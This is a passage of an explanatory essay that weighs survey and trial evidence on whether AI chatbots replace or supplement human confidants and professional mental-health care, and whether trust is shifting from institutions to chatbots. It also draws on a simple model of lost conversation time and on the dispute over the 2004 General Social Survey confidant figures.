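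Combining sources of support was common among students in England before many of them used chatbots. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the 2023 wave of the same survey, 27% of students had received mental health support over a year, and more than half of those had used several sources. For many students, a chatbot may have been an addition to sources they already used, such as a friend or a school counsellor. Still, 63.2% of the chatbot users wanted more support than they had received. The chatbot may have been a poor substitute for something better, or teenagers in serious trouble may try everything available and still need more.

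Adults also still name other people far more often than AI. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,805 Americans aged 18–49 in October 2025 to choose up to three sources they usually turn to with mental health concerns. About 60% chose family, 58% friends and 19% general AI tools, while 13% said they turn to no one. People without a close friend to confide in were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health, although one would expect them to be if chatbots mainly served people who had nobody.

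### Why a single survey can't show which came first

Rutgers University's *AI Chatbots May Change How Young Adults Seek Mental Health Support* describes a survey of 1,500 people aged 18 to 24, which researchers from Rutgers and Harvard published in *JAMA Network Open* on 30 November 2026. Of those surveyed, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support. Recent users were more likely than others to talk to friends and family about some issues, but no more likely to seek professional help.

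The result for friends and family is evidence against the idea that young users talk only to their chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots send people to their friends. Ruth might have sorted out her thoughts with ChatGPT and then rung Tom. Tom might have listened to her first and suggested ChatGPT for when he is asleep. Or a break-up might have led her to talk to both in the same week. Her answers to a single survey would be identical in all three cases. Researchers would have to question her again later to learn the order, and even then, as with the panels of companion users, something else might have caused both her chatbot use and her call to Tom.

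The result for professionals is harder to interpret, because people in distress use chatbots more. Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues surveyed 584 Israeli adults in November 2025, all of whom had used generative AI in the past year. NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, says that 29.3% had asked AI for emotional support, coping advice or help with mental health. Among those in severe psychological distress, 47% had. The researchers counted a single conversation the same as a daily habit and did not assess whether the conversations helped. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* reports a similar pattern among American college students, 18% of whom had used AI for mental health. Those with more severe symptoms were more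 likely to have done so.

Distress also leads people to see professionals, so we would expect chatbot users to see them more often than non-users even if chatbots had no effect. If they don't, chatbots may be keeping some users from seeing a professional. Suppose half of users are in distress, compared with a fifth of non-users, and that without chatbots, 40% of people in distress and 5% of other people would see a professional. Then 22.5% of users would see one, compared with 12% of non-users. If a survey instead found 12% in both groups, chatbots could have cut the share of users seeing a professional by almost half, even though the survey showed no difference between the groups.

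Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing users and non-users who are equally distressed, although a short questionnaire measures distress only roughly. Harmless explanations could also account for the Rutgers result. Many young people may ask a chatbot about problems that don't need a professional, such as a flatmate never washing up, and others may want a therapist but be unable to afford one.

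*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 by RAND, an American research institute, in November 2025. Of those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7% had also used a chatbot for mental health advice. The figure for everyone else works out to about 17%. Distress could easily explain the whole difference, because the researchers adjusted only for things like age, sex and region, so theearlier figures don't show that chatbots lead young people to doctors. They also imply that about 70% of the chatbot users had not spoken to a physician about their mental health in those six months, though some of them will have had no need to.

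### What secrecy could cost

RAND had asked young people a similar question in February and March 2025. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), McBain, Bozick and colleagues found that 13.1% had used generative AI for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous. By the November survey, only about nine months later, this had risen to 19.2%.

The rise is probably real, but it doesn't show that young people came to rely on chatbots more heavily. In the second survey, the researchers added "stressed" to the list of feelings, so a student who had asked ChatGPT how to stay calm before an exam could now be counted. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, but as a share of all respondents they barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%. Almost all the growth was among people who sought advice less than once a month. It also seems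 to have come mostly from teenagers under 18, whose rate went from about 8% to 16%, while the rate among those aged 18–21 rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%.

In the second survey, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician, and some had told both.

These figures measure whether users told anyone about the chatbot, not whether they told anyone about the problem. If Ruth tells Tom that she isn't sleeping but doesn't mention that she also told ChatGPT, she is counted in the 63.3%. There is some evidence that this is common. Young people who had discussed their mental health with a physician, and so had told someone about the problem, were no more likely than other users to have told anyone about the chatbot. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from fewer than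 200 users, but it is a reason not to read the 63.3% as the share who told no one about their problem.

If people do hide the problem itself, the harm could be serious, because friends and relatives often notice trouble before the person does anything about it. Tom might hear that Ruth sounds worse than last month, or see that she has lost weight. He can tell her to see a doctor, ask next week whether she has been, and drive her there if she hasn't. ChatGPT can also suggest a doctor, but it depends on what Ruth chooses to type. A representative of ELEM, an Israeli youth charity, described a teenager who talks about his self-harm and loneliness only with a chatbot, and not with his parents, friends or any professional. Okechukwu and colleagues worry that students who use only AI may be harder for services to find and support.

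Keeping only the chatbot secret does less harm. McBain and colleagues point out that clinicians can't correct a chatbot's bad advice if they don't know the patient is using one. For example, if ChatGPT has told a patient that her tablets are probably making her worse, her doctor needs to know that before asking why she stopped taking them.

Whether chatbots reduce the number of people who get care depends on how many people confide in a chatbot or a friend, and on how often each leads to care. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who need a doctor, 30 would tell a friend if there were no chatbots, and those friends would get 10 of them to an appointment. With chatbots, none of the 30 tells a friend, but all 100 tell a chatbot, which suggests seeing a doctor. If one in ten follows the suggestion, 10 people see a doctor, the same as before. At one in five, the number rises to 20, and at one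 in twenty it falls to 5. So a chatbot could be much less persuasive than a friend and still get more people into care, because many people in trouble tell no friend. Nobody has measured how often people follow such suggestions well enough to say which rate is closest to the truth.

### What people would get without a chatbot

The possibility that chatbots replace human help is less worrying if people would not have received that help anyway. Even before chatbots were common, many people who needed care didn't get it. McBain and colleagues cite figures showing that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had an episode of major depression in a year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. *Alter egos alter engagement*, a study of chatbots for mental wellbeing, cites a 2023–24 survey of American college students in which 78% reported some need for help with emotional problems, but only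 36% had received counselling in the past year. It also cites an older estimate that Americans typically waited 11 years between their first symptoms and their first treatment. If a chatbot delayed treatment by a few more weeks, that would hardly matter, but it would matter if the chatbot eased symptoms just enough that people put off treatment for another year.

Cost, stigma and waiting lists contribute to these gaps, and a chatbot partly avoids each of them. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, reports that people in Britain often use chatbots while they wait a long time for treatment, and that the price of therapy drives their use among young people in China. Someone who is ashamed to be seen in a counsellor's waiting room can type to ChatGPT in bed. A researcher on the RAND surveys thinks chatbots may help make up for the shortage of clinicians, provided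 their advice is sound (Powell, 2026, *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*).

However, unmet need can't explain most of the use among teenagers. If 18% of teenagers have major depression in a year and 40% of those go without care, about 7% of all teenagers are depressed and untreated. In RAND's second survey, about 16% of those aged 12 to 17 had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Even if every depressed and untreated teenager had done so, that group would make up less than half of the users. Untreated anxiety is also common and would raise the share, but many of the remaining users must have had milder troubles, the kind teenagers have usually taken to friends and parents or kept to themselves.

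For people who would otherwise wait for help, a good chatbot may be much better than nothing. The Washington Times (2026) reports on an Israeli trial that divided 995 distressed students between a purpose-built AI "therapist" called Kai, a face-to-face therapy group and a waiting list. Students who used Kai did better than both other groups on depression, anxiety, wellbeing and life satisfaction, though not on post-traumatic stress. Kai's advantage over group therapy suggests that replacing a human service with a chatbot need not always leave the user worse off, at least if the chatbot is designed for the purpose. The trial is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, which most people actually use, and weaker still about the effect on a student's friends when the student no longer confides in them.

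### Do people see professionals less?

To find out which path is most common, researchers would ideally follow people's appointments before and after they start using a chatbot. Ueda and colleagues come closest, but they relied on people's own reports. In their survey, 638 people used AI for mental health in a typical week, and 511 of those had at some time seen a mental health professional. The researchers asked these 511 whether they saw professionals more or less often since they had started using AI this way:

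| Group | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Seeing a professional now | 172 | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24% | 61% | 15% |

Twice as many people reported a decrease as an increase, which fits the idea that chatbots replace human help better than the idea that they are a first step towards it. But people often stop seeing therapists for other reasons, such as recovering, moving house or losing their insurance. Without a comparison group of similar people who didn't use AI, we can't tell whether 28% is unusually high. Ueda and colleagues describe these as perceived changes and say that their study can't establish the cause.

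The comparison between the second and third rows is partly circular because it sorts people by whether they currently have a therapist. If Ruth stopped seeing her therapist after she began using ChatGPT, she is now among those who saw one only in the past. If ChatGPT persuaded her to go back, she is among those seeing one now. Many of the decreases therefore fall in one row and many of the increases in the other, whatever the cause. The rows don't establish that AI works as a complement for people in treatment and a substitute for people who have left it.

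The most worrying group is the heavy users, who used AI for their mental health every day or for long sessions several days a week. Half of them reported seeing professionals less often, and the odds of being a heavy user were about 2.4 times as high for people who had thought about suicide in the past year. If AI is drawing heavy users away from treatment, that would matter a great deal even if there are few of them. But they may have lost their treatment first and turned to AI because of it. The survey can't show which came first, and it included only 83 heavy users.

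Ueda and colleagues did not ask the other 127 AI users this question. These users had never seen a professional, and they may be the most important people in the survey for judging whether chatbots delay care. They would include Ruth if she had been about to make her first appointment and ChatGPT made her feel she could manage without it, but they would also include someone who would never have gone anyway.

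Experiments could show whether chatbots cause people to seek more or less human help, but existing ones don't measure this directly. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, for example, describes an experiment that randomly varied what students read about a chatbot and measured their intention to seek professional help, but many people who intend to ring a therapist never do. The trial in which Zhao and colleagues had Americans give up AI assistants is better evidence about informal help. They found that social support increased, which suggests that the assistants had been replacing some everyday help from people. The trial lasted two weeks, which is often too short to get a therapy appointment, so it doesn't settle whether the assistants affect the use of therapy.

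None of these studies links chatbot use to records of therapy sessions, doctors' visits or calls to crisis lines, so they do not settle whether chatbots lead people towards professional help or away from it. Counting total calls or visits would not settle it either. If calls to a crisis line fell as chatbots spread, callers might have found comfort elsewhere, or they might be in as much danger as before and no longer speaking to a person. A clinic with a long waiting list could learn more by offering a chatbot to a random half of the people on it. A year later, it could check how many in each half had kept their first appointment and how ill they were when they came.

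## Is trust moving from human institutions to chatbots?

Whether Ruth takes a problem to her doctor or the council depends partly on how much she trusts them. Some organisations believe chatbots are now drawing this trust away. Project Liberty told its newsletter readers in *Who do you trust more* (2025) that "trust is flowing away from institutions and toward digital companions."

The idea that trust is moving from human institutions to chatbots combines three claims: people have little trust in institutions, they trust chatbots more, and trusting chatbots makes them trust institutions less. Surveys support the first two, at least for some institutions and some groups. But a survey that compares levels of trust at a single time can't show that trust has moved.

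Much of the evidence comes from Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group. Each round includes about 1,000 people from around the world. In the fourth, in May 2025, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

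The Collective Intelligence Project has published other figures for what seems to be the same question. *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% for the March, May and August 2025 rounds combined, and *How the World Lives with AI* gives 55% for the whole year. If the 58% and the 50% are both right, the share who trusted their chatbot averaged only about 46% in the March and August rounds. That is a large swing for a few months, so the project may have counted the answers differently. All of these figures are still far above 28%.

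The report on the whole year also states that 58% of people trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives, which is different from 58% trusting chatbots. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust their representatives, the share who trust only the chatbot could range from 30% (if everyone who trusts representatives also trusts the chatbot) to 58% (if nobody trusts both). The project probably misdescribed the share who trust chatbots as the share who trust them more than representatives.

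### Who took part

*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes how the project recruits paid participants through the website Prolific. Each region gets places in proportion to its population. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country. In regions where participants are harder to reach, places go to whoever signs up first. Participants spend about 30 minutes online, answering questions in one of seven languages and voting on statements.

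The project calls this a representative sample of the globe. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested that description from within the project, using a measure of how closely a sample matches a population:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum over all groups of the gap between a group's share of the sample and its share of the population)

An index of 1 is a perfect match. The fourth round scored 0.64 by country, meaning 36% of participants would have to be replaced with people from other countries for the sample to match the world's population. When Hadfield grouped people by country, sex and age together, the score fell to 0.36, though even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79. Hadfield counted 57 countries in the round, rather than the 70 reported in the project's posts.

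Researchers can correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise. Hadfield calculates that after this correction, the fourth round's 1,050 responses were about as precise as a random sample of 233 people. The margin of error on the 58% is then around 6 percentage points, so the 30-point gap between chatbots and elected officials is very unlikely to be due to chance.

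A more serious problem is that the panel's members may not be typical, as with other online panels. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares two American samples from late 2024, one from Prolific and one designed to represent the country. In the Prolific sample, 64% had conversed with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the other. The Prolific members also saw less risk in AI, and demographic differences didn't explain this. The same may not hold in other countries, but participants in Global Dialogues seem to be unusually keen users of AI. In the project's report on the year, 67% use AI for emotional support at least monthly, while Pew found that 10% of US adults ever do.

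Trust in chatbots also varies widely between countries. The polling company Morning Consult tracks *net trust* in ChatGPT, the share of people who trust the brand to do the right thing minus the share who don't. In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) puts it at 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. The 58% comes from a sample that roughly follows the world's population and so includes many people from countries where trust in ChatGPT is high, which makes it a poor guide to what Americans or Canadians think.

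### Trusting a chatbot to help and trusting it to govern

In the fourth round, 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. So at least 20% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests but did not agree that AI could make better decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the 38% as "the global public", although they are a minority. The share is still surprisingly large, and larger than the share who trusted elected officials.

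Trust in a chatbot differs from trust in a politician because the two have different jobs. When Ruth asks ChatGPT about care for her mother, it has only her request to deal with. Her representative has to weigh her wish for more home care against a neighbour's wish for lower taxes, and even an excellent representative can't act in the best interests of every constituent on every question. Ruth also chose her chatbot and can switch to another at any time, but she may have voted against her representative. If ChatGPT had to decide which care homes to close, some people would probably trust it less.

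The rest of the project's ranking partly fits this explanation. Family doctors, who treat one patient at a time, rank above chatbots, while civil servants and corporations rank below them. But public research institutions, which don't serve individuals in the same way, also rank above chatbots. Perhaps people also value expertise, or distance from party politics.

People can trust their doctors more than ChatGPT and still ask ChatGPT first because it is quicker. The heavy chatbot users who report seeing professionals less often may therefore trust those professionals as much as ever.

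The share of participants who trusted faith and community leaders was about 12 points lower than the share who trusted chatbots, and the share who distrusted them was about 13 points higher. The project groups the two kinds of leader together, so it has no separate result for clergy. Many of the people who distrust a priest may also never have confided in one. In the American comparison of samples, 36% of the Prolific members were not religious, against 22% of the representative sample. A lifelong atheist who trusts ChatGPT more than a priest has not moved trust from the church to a chatbot. Answers from regular churchgoers would be more informative, especially if researchers had asked them the same question before they started using chatbots.

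### Trust in chatbots and distrust of their makers

According to the project's report on the year, 55% of participants trust AI chatbots, but only about 34% trust the companies that make them. This seems inconsistent, because OpenAI decides how ChatGPT responds to Ruth.

However, the project's questions about chatbots and AI companies differed slightly. According to its description, the project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but it asked whether AI companies do what is right. Ruth could believe that ChatGPT gives her good advice about her mother and also that OpenAI treats artists unfairly by training on their work.

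The project argues that the gap makes society vulnerable, because companies that people distrust can influence them through products they trust. The concern is reasonable even if each answer makes sense on its own. Ruth trusts ChatGPT because of how it has behaved with her so far, and OpenAI could change that behavior with its next update. But the survey doesn't show whether companies are using this influence against their users.

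Distrust of AI companies also doesn't make people turn to government. Laughlin reports a May 2026 survey that asked 1,048 Americans whom they trust to use AI responsibly. Net trust was −14 points for AI companies, −28 for the federal government and −1 for healthcare providers. Only friends (+5), family (+7) and the respondents themselves (+16) had positive scores. On this question at least, Americans trusted the people they know more than any institution.

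### How people can use chatbots and think badly of them

Americans are much more sceptical about confiding in chatbots than participants in Global Dialogues. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from 22–28 June 2026. In the survey, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. For depression, the figures were 36% and 17%. Opinion was more evenly split on stress, at 29% and 22%.

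| Age | Hurt people who use them for loneliness | Help | Not sure | "Hurt" as a share of those who chose hurt or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |
| All adults | 39% | 19% | 27% | 67% |

Adults under 30 were the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people, but mainly because fewer of them were unsure. They were also twice as likely as the oldest group to say that chatbots help. Among people who took a side, the over-65s were the most negative (last column). Younger adults use chatbots for emotional support far more than older adults do, but they are not noticeably more favourable than everyone else. Asian Americans were the exception among the racial and ethnic groups surveyed, with 37% saying that chatbots help lonely people and 25% that they hurt.

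Chatbots can be both widely used and poorly regarded because the users and the sceptics may be different people. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice. In June, 51% of that age group did not say that chatbots hurt lonely people. Every young user could belong to that 51%, in which case none of them would be using something they consider harmful.

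In practice the groups probably overlap, because people seem to judge their own use more kindly than other people's. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a survey of 496 Americans in which 10% said chatbots had made them less lonely and 5% said lonelier. Another 45% had noticed no change, and most of the rest had never used one. About twice as many people reported a benefit as a harm, whereas in Pew's survey about twice as many expected harm as benefit. Part of the difference is that Pew asked about people who turn to chatbots because they are lonely, while Verasight's respondents included people who use them only for practical tasks such as finding recipes. But people also tend to believe that media affect others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect.

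Users' reports aren't necessarily more accurate than outsiders' opinions. In the French trial, participants enjoyed their daily conversations with AI but became lonelier than the control group. Someone like that might sincerely tell Verasight that chatbots hadn't harmed her.

People also have other reasons to use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) found that people's views of chatbots' effects on their own productivity, knowledge and creativity were more positive than negative. Someone who already has ChatGPT open for work may confide in it too, even if she thinks confiding in chatbots is generally unhealthy.

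Most participants in Global Dialogues don't believe AI cares about them, yet 70.5% use it for emotional support. Project Liberty sees this as a paradox, but people often trust things that can't care about them. They trust a thermometer or a satnav because it has usually been right, and they could trust ChatGPT's advice for the same reason.

Americans are using chatbots more but trusting AI less. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots grew from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. ChatGPT's net trust in the United States also fell slightly over the year to April 2026, though it rose by about 10 points in India and 11 in Indonesia. It therefore looks doubtful that Americans are coming to trust chatbots more, whatever is happening to their trust in human institutions.

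### Does trusting a chatbot make people trust institutions less?

The Collective Intelligence Project has claimed, with varying confidence, that trust is moving from human institutions to chatbots. In one post it writes that it is "too early to tell" but that there may be a historic transfer of trust from democratic institutions to algorithms. In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, it describes trust as already shifting to chatbots "in real time". Its evidence in both is that chatbots score higher than politicians on trust.

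Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* notes that Americans' trust in government has been low for decades, so it was low long before chatbots existed. If 28% of people trusted elected officials before they had chatbots and 28% still do, officials have lost no trust overall, even though 58% trust a chatbot. To establish that trust has moved, researchers would at least have to show that trust in officials fell among people who came to trust chatbots.

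Trust in national governments has changed little overall as chatbots have spread. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) gives results for the member countries that took part in all three waves of its survey. On average, 43.2% of people in these countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, compared with 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in late 2025. The OECD suggests that the pandemic had boosted trust in 2021 and that inflation may have contributed to the fall by 2023.

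These averages rule out a large general fall in trust but not a small effect. If a tenth of adults confide in chatbots and each becomes 5 percentage points less likely to trust the government, the national figure falls by half a percentage point. Changes in prices or a popular new prime minister could easily hide that. The OECD also finds that trust in national government is closely linked to whether people think its decisions are responsive and based on evidence, so a government could gain trust for those reasons while chatbots slightly reduced it.

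Comparisons between countries don't suggest that trusting governments more means trusting chatbots less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 76% of Indonesians and 70% of Thais trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans. Net trust in ChatGPT, as measured by Morning Consult, is also much higher in Indonesia (55) and Thailand (46) than in the United States (18). These results don't show that trusting ChatGPT makes people trust their government. People in some countries may just be more willing to say they trust things, and three countries are too few to establish a pattern.

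Even if people who trust chatbots more are found to trust institutions less, their distrust of institutions could have come first and led them to chatbots, as loneliness could. If the council has ignored three of Ruth's letters about her mother, she may have turned to ChatGPT because she no longer trusted the council.

A chatbot could also raise or lower her trust. If ChatGPT tells her that her mother is entitled to a free assessment and an official then refuses one, she may conclude that the council is dishonest. But if it explains why the council has to assess her mother's savings first, a refusal that seemed arbitrary may start to look fair. Tech and Social Cohesion describes a chatbot in Pakistan that explains the constitution in plain language and, according to the OECD, has helped people understand their legal rights. This might lead them to trust the courts more, or to realise how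 often the courts have failed them.

Experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers could recruit people who are about to apply for a benefit or appeal a decision, and randomly assign some to get advice from a chatbot and others from a human adviser or an official website. They would measure trust in the institution before the application, soon after the decision and again a year later. As in experiments on loneliness, they would need thousands of participants to detect a small effect, and would also have to include people who rarely use AI.

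Such an experiment should also check whether the chatbot's advice is correct, because losing trust in an institution is sometimes justified. Ruth is right to trust the council less after the refusal if it does owe her mother an assessment, but not if ChatGPT invented the entitlement and the official told her the truth.

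## How could private habits change a whole population's relationships, and has it happened?

Surveys and trials mostly measure people one at a time. A simple model can add up many people's habits and include the friends who would otherwise have listened to them.

### A model of 100 people

Imagine 100 people whose friends are all among the same 100. Each week, 27 of them spend an hour each confiding in a chatbot. The diversion ratio is 0.3, so 18 minutes of each hour would otherwise have gone to a person. The lost conversation is then:

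27 users × 1 hour × 0.3 = 8.1 hours a week

The users lose 8.1 hours of confiding in their friends, which their friends would have spent listening. If the ratio is −0.1 instead, because talking to the chatbot leads people to talk to each other slightly more, the group gains 2.7 hours of conversation.

These inputs are illustrative. The 27 is borrowed from the Elon survey, which counted people who had used AI even for amusement in the past six months, so it is probably too high for people who confide every week. The hour and the two ratios are just round numbers. Other inputs give very different results:

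| Users out of 100 | Time each per week | Diversion ratio | Conversation between people per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 hour | 0.3 | 8.1 hours lost |
| 27 | 1 hour | 0.6 | 16.2 hours lost |
| 27 | 1 hour | −0.1 | 2.7 hours gained |
| 10 | 1 hour | 0.3 | 3 hours lost |
| 27 | 10 minutes | 0.3 | 1.4 hours lost |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 0.3 | Half an hour lost |

The model multiplies its three inputs, so doubling any one doubles the result, but some are much better known than others. Among American adults, the share of users is probably between 10% and 27%. The time per user is less certain. If one in ten ChatGPT users confided in it during a given week in mid-2025, OpenAI's message counts suggest that each spent only about 8 to 20 minutes doing so, though the counts miss some confiding and a few people spend hours.

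The diversion ratio is the least known input and the most important, because it alone determines whether people gain or lose time together. In the French trial, people who confided in AI every day saw less of friends and family, and in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people saw more of others after giving AI up. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation between heavier use of Character.AI and less time with people in person. These results suggest a ratio above zero, but they are not enough to determine whether the ratio for confiding is nearer 0.05 or 0.5. Zhao's participants used AI mostly for practical tasks, so even an exact ratio from that trial might not apply to Ruth's evening.

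A loss of 8.1 hours would be a small share of the time people spend socialising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 35 minutes a day socialising face to face in 2025, or about 408 hours a week for 100 people. Counting both the speaker and the listener, the model removes 16.2 hours a week, which is about 4% of that total, or 1.4 minutes per person per day. The loss of face-to-face time would be smaller still, because some of the lost conversations would have been phone calls, which the Bureau counts separately. However, the loss could be a much larger share of the time people spend confiding, since most socialising involves nothing very private.

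The total also doesn't show who loses the time. Suppose three of the 27 users spend seven hours a week each with the chatbot and the other 24 spend 15 minutes each. The group still uses the chatbot for 27 hours a week and, at a ratio of 0.3, loses 8.1 hours of human conversation. But the three heavy users lose more than two hours each, while the others lose less than five minutes each.

### How the effect could spread between friends

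In the model so far, Tom loses the time that Ruth gives to ChatGPT but otherwise behaves as before. In reality, he may respond. The chatbot trials did not follow users' friends, so what follows is reasoning about what could happen, not a finding.

When Ruth tells her friend Tom about a quarrel with her sister, he learns that she trusts him, she learns that he won't think less of her, and both feel closer. If she tells ChatGPT instead, neither of them learns this. A few months later, Tom's father falls ill. Ruth hasn't told Tom anything serious for a while, so he may feel they aren't close enough for him to ring her in tears. He keeps it to himself or tells ChatGPT. Ruth then hears less from Tom, which gives her one less reason to confide in him next time.

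Suppose each lost hour of being confided in leads a friend to confide a quarter of an hour less in return, and that this loss has the same effect on the next person. The total loss is then:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 8.1 ÷ 0.75 = 10.8 hours

If every hour lost leads friends to cut back by another half hour, the total loss is 16.2 hours, twice the original 8.1. Friends might instead give some of the freed time to other people. If Ruth takes up less of Tom's time and he spends a third of the time saved listening to somebody else, the original loss would shrink to 5.4 hours.

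Norms could then change the behaviour of people who have no connection to Ruth. Once most people talk to a chatbot first about their quarrels, friends may ask anyone who still rings them at ten at night if they have tried ChatGPT. People would also have less influence on each other's ideas of what is normal.

Social media is a partial analogy. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that many people use social media because other people do, and that many would be better off if everyone used it less. Ruth doesn't have this reason to use ChatGPT, which works just as well for her if nobody she knows uses it. But she could end up in a similar trap for a different reason. If her friends no longer expect people to call and confide in them, calling becomes more awkward, and she may settle for the chatbot even though she would rather talk to Tom.

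The chain could also run the other way. Ruth calms down by talking to ChatGPT, works out what she wants to say to her sister, and rings Tom the next day to ask about his week. Tom has heard about the sister many times, so he enjoys this call more than he would have enjoyed another one about her. When his father falls ill, he thinks of Ruth as someone with time for him. The same arithmetic applies to gains. If each extra hour leads a friend to confide a quarter of an hour more, the 2.7 hours gained become 3.6.

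Zhao and colleagues raise the possibility that chatbots could also leave people more time for each other by speeding up their chores. In their trial, though, people saw more of others when they went without AI, which is evidence against this being the main effect. But the trial lasted two weeks, which is too short for friends to change what they expect of each other, and the participants' friends presumably kept using AI. If a whole circle of friends had given it up together, the effect might have been larger.

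### The confidants Americans may never have lost

If chatbots were changing friendship on a large scale, the change should eventually appear in national surveys. But an earlier dispute shows that such surveys can be badly misleading.

In 1985 and again in 2004, the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, asked respondents to name the people they had discussed important matters with in the past six months. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006), in *Social Isolation in America*, reported that the average number of names had fallen from 2.94 to 2.08, and that the share of respondents who named nobody had risen from 10.0% to 24.6%. The number of confidants outside the family fell most, from 1.42 to 0.88.

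The finding received wide press coverage. According to Pew Research Center's *Social Isolation and New Technology* (2009), the three sociologists suggested that new technologies such as the internet and mobile phones might have contributed. They also warned that their data might overstate the number of isolated people.

Fischer (2009), in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, argued that the fall was almost certainly an artefact of the survey, not a change in people's lives. Answers to other questions conflicted with the reported fall. In the 2002 GSS, only about 5% of people had no friend or relative close enough to discuss personal problems with, even though the question excluded colleagues and family at home. In 2004, 80% of those who were recorded as naming no confidant also said they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives. When McPherson had 839 of the 2004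 respondents interviewed again in 2006, their answers were more like those from 1985 than their own from 2004.

Fischer also looked at who had apparently become isolated. He picked out people who were married, had postgraduate degrees and had struck the interviewer as friendly. All 102 people in this group named a confidant in the two 1980s surveys, but 18% of the 88 in the 2004 survey did not. It is hard to think of a social change that would leave so many people like this without a confidant, when most of them lived with a spouse they could have named.

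Recording errors could easily have produced the apparent increase in people with no confidants between 1985 and 2004. Fischer took the 1985 answers and moved a random 20% of people into the group with no confidants, as if the interviewers or their software had recorded them wrongly. This produced 27% with no confidants, close to the 25% in the 2004 data. The survey organisation found 41 people it had wrongly recorded as naming nobody, but they were far too few to explain the result. McPherson and colleagues corrected their figures to about 8% in 1985 and 23% in 2004 and kept their conclusion.

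Researchers have since proposed several explanations. The 2004 interviewers had just asked people for details of the organisations they belonged to, including a leader's name and telephone number, and some people may have named no confidants to avoid more such questions. However, Fischer points out that people who belonged to no organisations, and so weren't asked those questions, were also about four times as likely to name nobody in 2004 as in 1987. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin found that the number of names depended heavily on the interviewer (abstract reproduced in Lewis, 2013, *Buddy system*). Lee and Bearman (2017), in *Important Matters in Political Context*, found that people named far fewer confidants around the time of the first presidential debate of 2004. They think the debate led people to take "important matters" to mean politics.

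Several of these explanations could be partly right. Fischer concluded that the 2004 data can't be used to determine how Americans' networks had changed, and his best guess from other surveys was that they had changed little. So the internet and mobile phones were suspected of causing a loss that may never have happened.

The same could easily happen with chatbots. Suppose a survey next year finds that the share of people who name no confidant has doubled. Before blaming ChatGPT, researchers should check whether people also report fewer close friends and fewer evenings out, and whether the change is larger among people who use chatbots or whose friends do. If the change is just as large among 80-year-olds who have never used a chatbot, the questionnaire is a more likely cause. Chatbots also create a new wording problem, because Ruth might wonder whether ChatGPT counts as someone she discusses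 important matters with.

Asking people about their confidants is useful because a time diary can't show whether friends have stopped confiding in each other. But the General Social Survey interviewed only about 1,500 people each time, so a rise from 10% to 12% in the share with no confidant could easily be chance.

### When the internet seemed to make people lonely

In the 1990s, Robert Kraut, who also worked on the 2026 trial by Zhao and colleagues, measured the effects of a new technology more directly. In *Internet paradox*, Kraut and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more became lonelier and less socially involved, and had more symptoms of depression. The researchers called this a paradox because people had used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does them good.

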